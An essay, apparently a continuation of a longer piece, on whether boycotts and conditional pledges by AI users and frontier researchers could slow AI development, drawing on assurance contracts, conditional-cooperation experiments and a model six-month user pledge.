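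The most visible effect was at Anthropic. By Monday 2 March, after a weekend of calls to cancel ChatGPT, Claude had climbed to the top of the free-app chart in Apple's American store. The service briefly failed that morning because of what the company called "unprecedented" demand. Anthropic's own figures, reported by QOSHE, show that free users had grown by more than 60 per cent since the start of the year and paid subscriptions had more than doubled. Part of that growth must have come before the dispute. The figures also don't show how much OpenAI lost, because a new Claude user may have kept ChatGPT or never used it.

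Measuring OpenAI's loss would require knowing how many more people cancelled than usual and how many of them returned. The revenue reported in September isn't enough to calculate the loss, because nobody knows what revenue would have been without the boycott. The limits OpenAI described in its Pentagon agreement are weak evidence that the protest affected policy, because OpenAI announced them just as the protest was starting.

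According to Attack of the Fanboy, Dana Fisher, a sociologist at American University, told a reporter that a small wave of cancellations rarely sways a company, but a large enough one can create pressure. How large it must be depends on the decision. A loss of $360 million a year is tiny beside OpenAI's revenue, but it exceeds the $200 million contract that Anthropic had put at risk. A company that expected such a loss might reasonably turn down a contract of that size, but it would be less likely to do so over a loss of $36 million, particularly if it hoped the contract would lead to others. This supports Bregman's preference for a narrow target, since a boycott far too small to change how fast a company trains its models might still change whom it sells them to.

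### Why changing supplier doesn't slow the frontier

QuitGPT recommended Claude and Google's Gemini among its alternatives to ChatGPT, so much of the money could simply go to other frontier developers. If customers move an amount *M*, OpenAI would have spent a share *a* of it on training, and the new supplier spends a share *b*, then total spending on training changes by

*M* × (*b* − *a*).

When customers switch from OpenAI to another supplier, total spending on training falls only if the new supplier spends a smaller share of their money on training than OpenAI would have. If customers moved $100 million from a company that spent 40 per cent on training to one that spent 50 per cent, spending on training would rise by $10 million. Investors would also have little reason to lose confidence in the industry, because a million people who left ChatGPT for Claude would still be willing to pay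 for a chatbot.

Switching developers can even make a pause harder. Paying the leading developer may help it advance the frontier faster, while paying its nearest rival may narrow the gap between them, so that the leader can achieve less by pausing alone. Anthropic's current policy requires it to hold back a dangerous model only while it is ahead, so a boycott that strengthened its closest competitor could weaken that commitment.

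Customers who switch may still influence how companies behave. In March, Anthropic gained customers because it had refused a military contract, and its rivals could see that. A boycott aimed at slowing development could apply the same pressure by favouring companies that delayed training or accepted inspection. But QuitGPT was about political donations and military use, so it gave companies no reason to train more slowly.

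Someone who wants to stop funding frontier development would have to stop paying for chatbots or choose a service that pays nothing to a frontier developer. Some of the smaller services that QuitGPT recommended may qualify. A small company that runs freely available open-weight models on its own machines would qualify, but one that resells access to Claude or GPT passes part of each payment to the companies the user meant to leave.

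## Can "I will stop if others stop" be made to work?

Someone who says "I will stop using AI if others stop" may be waiting for a government to enact a pause, or for enough other people to make the same promise. A promise that depends on other people helps meet its own condition, because each new signer brings the total one closer to the number needed. A promise that depends on a government does little to bring about a pause. It might show legislators that a voter would accept one, but a petition would show them the same thing without anyone promising to give up anything.

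Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* asked Americans to walk out on 20 October 2026 and set no minimum number of participants. A fixed date with no minimum suits a protest that takes each person one day. People who would have to give up a useful tool for months have more reason to ask first how many others will join them.

### Contracts that bind nobody until enough people sign

An assurance contract binds its signers only once a set number of people have signed. The fundraising site Kickstarter uses one, charging backers only if a project reaches its target. Several American states have also agreed to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once the participating states control a majority of electors. Maryland signed first, in 2007, and the agreement has still not taken effect.

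Such a contract removes the risk of stopping alone. In the assurance game described earlier, a developer that paused alone got 0. Under a contract that binds both developers or neither, a signer gets at least 1, the payoff when both race, so it should sign if it sees any chance that its rival will. The same reasoning works in the prisoner's dilemma, but there each developer would gain by breaking the contract (4 instead of 3), so somebody would have to enforce it.

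People who expect the contract to fail may still not bother to sign, which makes it fail. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed paying the people who signed if a contract gets too few signatures. Suppose 1,000 people would each gain 15 units if they all stopped using AI, each would lose 10 by stopping, and the contract binds them only if all 1,000 sign.

| One person's choice | The other 999 sign | Somebody else refuses |
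|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Sign an ordinary contract | 5 | 0 |
| Sign a contract that pays 1 if it fails | 5 | 1 |

Under the ordinary contract, a person who expects somebody to refuse gains nothing by signing. With Tabarrok's payment, signing is better whatever the others do. If everyone sees this, they all sign, and the sponsor who offered the payment never has to pay it.

The payment is less effective if 600 signatures are enough. Someone who expects 600 others to sign could gain 5 by signing but 15 by refusing, because they would share the benefit and keep using AI. The payment removes the fear that the contract will fail, but not the temptation to free-ride. Requiring everyone to sign removes that temptation, but lets one stubborn person block the contract.

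Reaching the threshold doesn't guarantee that people will keep their word. Starting in 2001, the Free State Project asked libertarians to promise to move to New Hampshire within five years of the 20,000th signature. It reached that number in February 2016, but by 2022 only about 6,000 participants had moved. Moving house is a much bigger sacrifice than giving up a chatbot, and the earliest signers had well over a decade to change their minds. Even so, an organiser should expect many signers not to follow through, and set the threshold high enough to allow for them.

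### How one person can stop a crowd

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that two almost identical crowds can behave very differently. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 acts first. That prompts the person with threshold 1 to join in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 take part.

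If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the first person would still act, but nobody else would act after seeing only one person do so, so the total would stay at one. An observer might conclude that this crowd hardly cares about the cause, although 99 of its members are as willing as before.

An assurance contract could close that gap. Suppose the person with threshold 0 and the two people with threshold 2 agree to act only if all three do. Each would then have two others acting with them, which is enough for all three. Once they act, the person with threshold 3 joins, and the rest follow up to 100. This agreement would have the same effect as changing the last person's mind.

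A failed AI boycott is therefore weak evidence about how many users would stop together. But real thresholds are much less evenly spread, and people mostly see what their friends and colleagues do rather than a running total. Many people may also have no threshold, because they would keep using AI even if everyone else stopped.

### Do people match what others do?

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, tested directly how many people contribute more when others do. They put 44 Zurich students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared project. A student who contributed *g* tokens ended up with

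20 − *g* + 0.4 × (the group's total contribution).

For each token contributed, the student who gave it got back 0.4 tokens, but the group got 1.6 in total. If all four students gave everything, each finished with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody gave anything. A student who gave everything while the others gave nothing finished with 8.

Each student first chose a fixed amount to contribute, then filled in a table with the amount they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. In each group, the experimenters randomly chose one student whose table would count and used the fixed amounts of the other three, so students had a financial reason to take every entry seriously. They played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

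| Response to the others' contributions | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gave more when the others gave more | 22 | 50% |
| Gave nothing, whatever the others gave | 13 | 30% |
| Gave more up to about 10 tokens, then less | 6 | 14% |
| Other patterns | 3 | 7% |

Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators exactly matched the other members' contributions at every level. Most of the rest tended to give somewhat less. Fischbacher and his co-authors think this explains why contributions usually fall when groups play repeatedly. Suppose three people copy the average of the other members' last contributions, while a fourth always gives nothing. If the three start with 10 tokens each, they give 6.7 each in the second round, 4.4 in the third and 3.0 in the fourth. By the same logic, a boycott whose members could see others cheating might shrink quickly even if most of them were willing to do their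 share.

*Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and again found that conditional cooperation was the most common response and free-riding was frequent. Very few people gave a fixed amount above zero whatever the others did. *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, a later study with a similar table, classed 43.6 per cent of participants as conditional cooperators and 24.8 per cent as free riders.

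The reason people respond this way is less certain. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues reported in 2016 that about half of players still looked like conditional cooperators when they played against computers and no other person could benefit. Some students may therefore have misunderstood the game, or assumed that the experimenters wanted their answers to vary.

The students earned about $21 on average, knew exactly what contributing a token would do, and had only three partners. AI users disagree about whether stopping would help, can't see what most other users do, and might lose far more than $21. The experiments give a campaign good reason to expect both conditional cooperators and committed free riders, but they can't show how many people would give up AI.

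Experiments on conditional cooperation suggest being careful about publishing how many people have signed up. Conditional cooperators cooperate if they believe that others will, as Gächter (2007) explains in a review of these experiments. A large total could encourage them, but a small one could discourage them just as much. An organiser might therefore sign up a few thousand people privately before publishing any figure.

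### The researchers' pledge

In May 2026 a LessWrong user proposed a conditional pledge for employees at frontier companies, whose work is much harder to replace than a subscription. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* sets out the plan:

1. A survey would ask employees whether they would sign any version of the pledge, and what would stop them.
2. Signers would promise to leave capability work for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at every frontier company signed. The proposer leaves both numbers open.
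3. A website would check where signers worked but keep their names secret. It would publish a count for each company under a label such as "Org. A".
4. If every company reached *N*, the website would publish the names and the signers would stop. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

The proposer thinks the plan could be useful even if nobody stopped work. A high count would show that many researchers were willing to make a personal sacrifice, which is stronger evidence of concern than a signature on an open letter. If few people signed, governments would have another reason not to rely on the industry to restrain itself. The second inference is doubtful, since a low count might only show that people feared losing their jobs.

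The fear would be reasonable. Researchers who walked out against their managers' wishes could be fired, and some lack the savings to go months without pay. Employees on H-1B visas would have 60 days to find another sponsor if they lost their jobs. Employees in China might also attract their government's attention. The website would have to verify work email addresses without alerting employers, and the proposer knows no risk-free way to do this. The survey would probably also need approval from a research ethics board, which would require a partner such as a university.

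The trigger is a bigger weakness. The proposer would start with seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of reaching *N* signers, the chance that all seven would do so is only 21 per cent. The first-day list of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier* suggests the true chance is much lower. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta accounted for all but 18 of its 1,134 signatures. Even if everyone on that list also took this far more demanding pledge, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek could have at most six signers each on average. Setting *N* at six would be too low to slow the largest companies, and setting it at 100 would probably mean the trigger is never met.

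By early December 2026 nobody appeared to have taken up the proposal, and its author had said from the start that they couldn't lead it. Employees have organised in other ways. After the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, some employees urged executives to pause development, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). A group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff also began helping workers hold their companies to safety commitments. Coxon didn't wait for anyone else. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* reports that he left two months before his company shares were due to vest. His resignation attracted a lot of attention, but a tenth or hundredth would probably attract less.

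A narrower agreement between two workforces seems more practical than a walkout at seven companies. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* gives the example of a new model design that would be harder to monitor. OpenAI's employees could refuse to build it in exchange for a promise from Anthropic's employees to strike if Anthropic built it. Neither company would then have to worry about the other going ahead, although Meta or DeepSeek still might. American law protects employees who act together over working conditions, but generally not those who strike over wider dangers. The blogger admits that this deal might be on the edge of what the law allows, but thinks companies would hesitate to dismiss dozens of researchers worth tens of millions of dollars each.

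The record of employee protest at Google is a reason for caution. After staff protested against Project Maven, a military contract, Google let it lapse in 2019, and Obsolete reports that Palantir took over the work. In 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. More than 600 employees objected when Google agreed in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks, according to Fortune (2026), but the deal went ahead. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes employees' leverage as apparently limited. But these employees mostly signed letters, which harm a company much less than losing the people who build its models.

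A researcher still has far more power than a user. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide, at most, can advance the frontier. If the number is 20,000, then 1,000 researchers are 5 per cent of the total, while 5 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users would be 45 million people. But this advantage may not last. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI could start to make researchers obsolete as soon as 2027, and one reply to the pledge proposal suggested that progress might already depend more on computing power than on people.

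A company that pauses alone may also lose researchers to rivals. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* suggests that companies warn staff if a pause is likely within a year and keep an up-to-date plan for giving them other roles. A pledge that covers capability work at any company would also help.

### What makes a personal promise credible

"I'll stop if a pause is enacted" is too vague to test. By the end of 2026, Trump and six company heads had signed a voluntary accord, OpenAI had halted some training for 11 days, and two members of Congress had introduced a bill. A user could reasonably say that none of these counted as a pause, and could say the same of almost anything that followed. To make the promise testable, a user would need to specify which countries have to take part, what work has to stop and whether the rule must have legal force.

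Other people also need to be able to check whether the promise has been kept. Colleagues can easily see that a researcher has stopped work. A user can show a cancelled subscription, but can't easily prove that they have stopped using free chatbots or a model on their own computer. A pledge that others can check should therefore focus mainly on payment.

Waiting can make stopping harder. Suppose a person would accept a loss of up to 15 units to take part in a joint halt, and would lose 10 by giving up AI today. If they come to rely on AI so much that the loss grows to 18 before a halt begins, they will want to break their promise. Some doctors may already depend on AI in this way. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of unassisted colonoscopies before they began using AI, and in 22 per cent afterwards.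 The researchers compared two periods rather than running a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the fall. If AI was the cause, a few months of using it can weaken even experienced people's skills.

A promise involves little expected sacrifice if its condition is unlikely to be met. If someone sees a 2 per cent chance of a pause in the next five years, promising to give up something worth 10 units if it happens means losing only 0.2 units on average. The promise may be sincere, but others can learn little from it about what that person would sacrifice. It can also become an excuse if the person feels they have already done their part. The promise would be more convincing if they did something now that meant giving up more than 0.2 units, such as campaigning for the pause.

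### A pledge that a user could sign

The following pledge is for users who pay for AI themselves. It depends mainly on other people's promises, and its last clause covers an enacted pause.

> (1) This pledge takes effect if 500,000 people, whose paid AI subscriptions the organiser has checked, sign it by 31 December 2027. (2) For six months, starting within 14 days of the pledge taking effect, I will not pay OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI for AI, or use their free chatbots. (3) I may return early to any company that publishes the terms on which it would join a coordinated pause, naming the rivals that have to join, the work that would stop and who would check. (4) I may still use AI that my employer requires or that I need because of a disability. (5) I have given the organiser a $20 deposit. I will get it back if I prove that I cancelled, or if the pledge never takes effect. Otherwise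 it goes to charity. (6) Until the pledge takes effect or expires, I will go without AI for one week every three months. (7) If my country enacts a pause, I will obey any limits on using AI and stop paying any company that inspectors find has broken it.

**Clause 1** sets a number that anyone can check and a date after which signers are released from the pledge. If 500,000 people cancelled $20 monthly plans, the companies would lose $60 million over six months. The target is ambitious because it is about three times the number of people who probably cancelled in the 2026 ChatGPT boycott. It counts signers across all the companies, so one company's customers can't block it the way xAI's employees could block the researchers' pledge.

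**Clause 2** names five developers so that signers can't switch from one to another. It leaves them free to run open-weight models on their own computers. The six-month limit lets signers know the most they would have to give up.

Clause 3 asks for something a company could do in weeks at little cost. A loss of $60 million, spread over five companies, wouldn't persuade any of them to stop training, but it might persuade one to publish a document. The first company to publish one would regain its own customers and could attract its rivals'. The organiser would have to reject vague terms, so the clause lists what they must contain.

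Clause 4 sets the exceptions in advance so that signers are less tempted to invent new ones. It exempts much of the heaviest use, because an employee who refused to use the company's AI could lose their job.

**Clause 5** gives signers a small financial reason to keep their word. In a trial in the Philippines, published by Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman in 2010, smokers could deposit money that they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11 per cent of those offered the account took it, but people offered it were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than those who weren't. A deposit would probably reduce the number of signers here too, but make each signature more believable. A sponsor could also use Tabarrok's idea and pay each signer an extra dollar if the pledge failed, which would cost at most about $500,000.

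Clause 6 keeps people able to work without AI and gives them a sense of what six months without it would be like. Someone who can't manage a week without it learns, before anyone relies on them, that they shouldn't sign.

Under **Clause 7**, signers would leave companies that break a pause, but they wouldn't have to give up AI whenever a pause begins. If inspectors never publish what they find, signers won't know which companies to leave.
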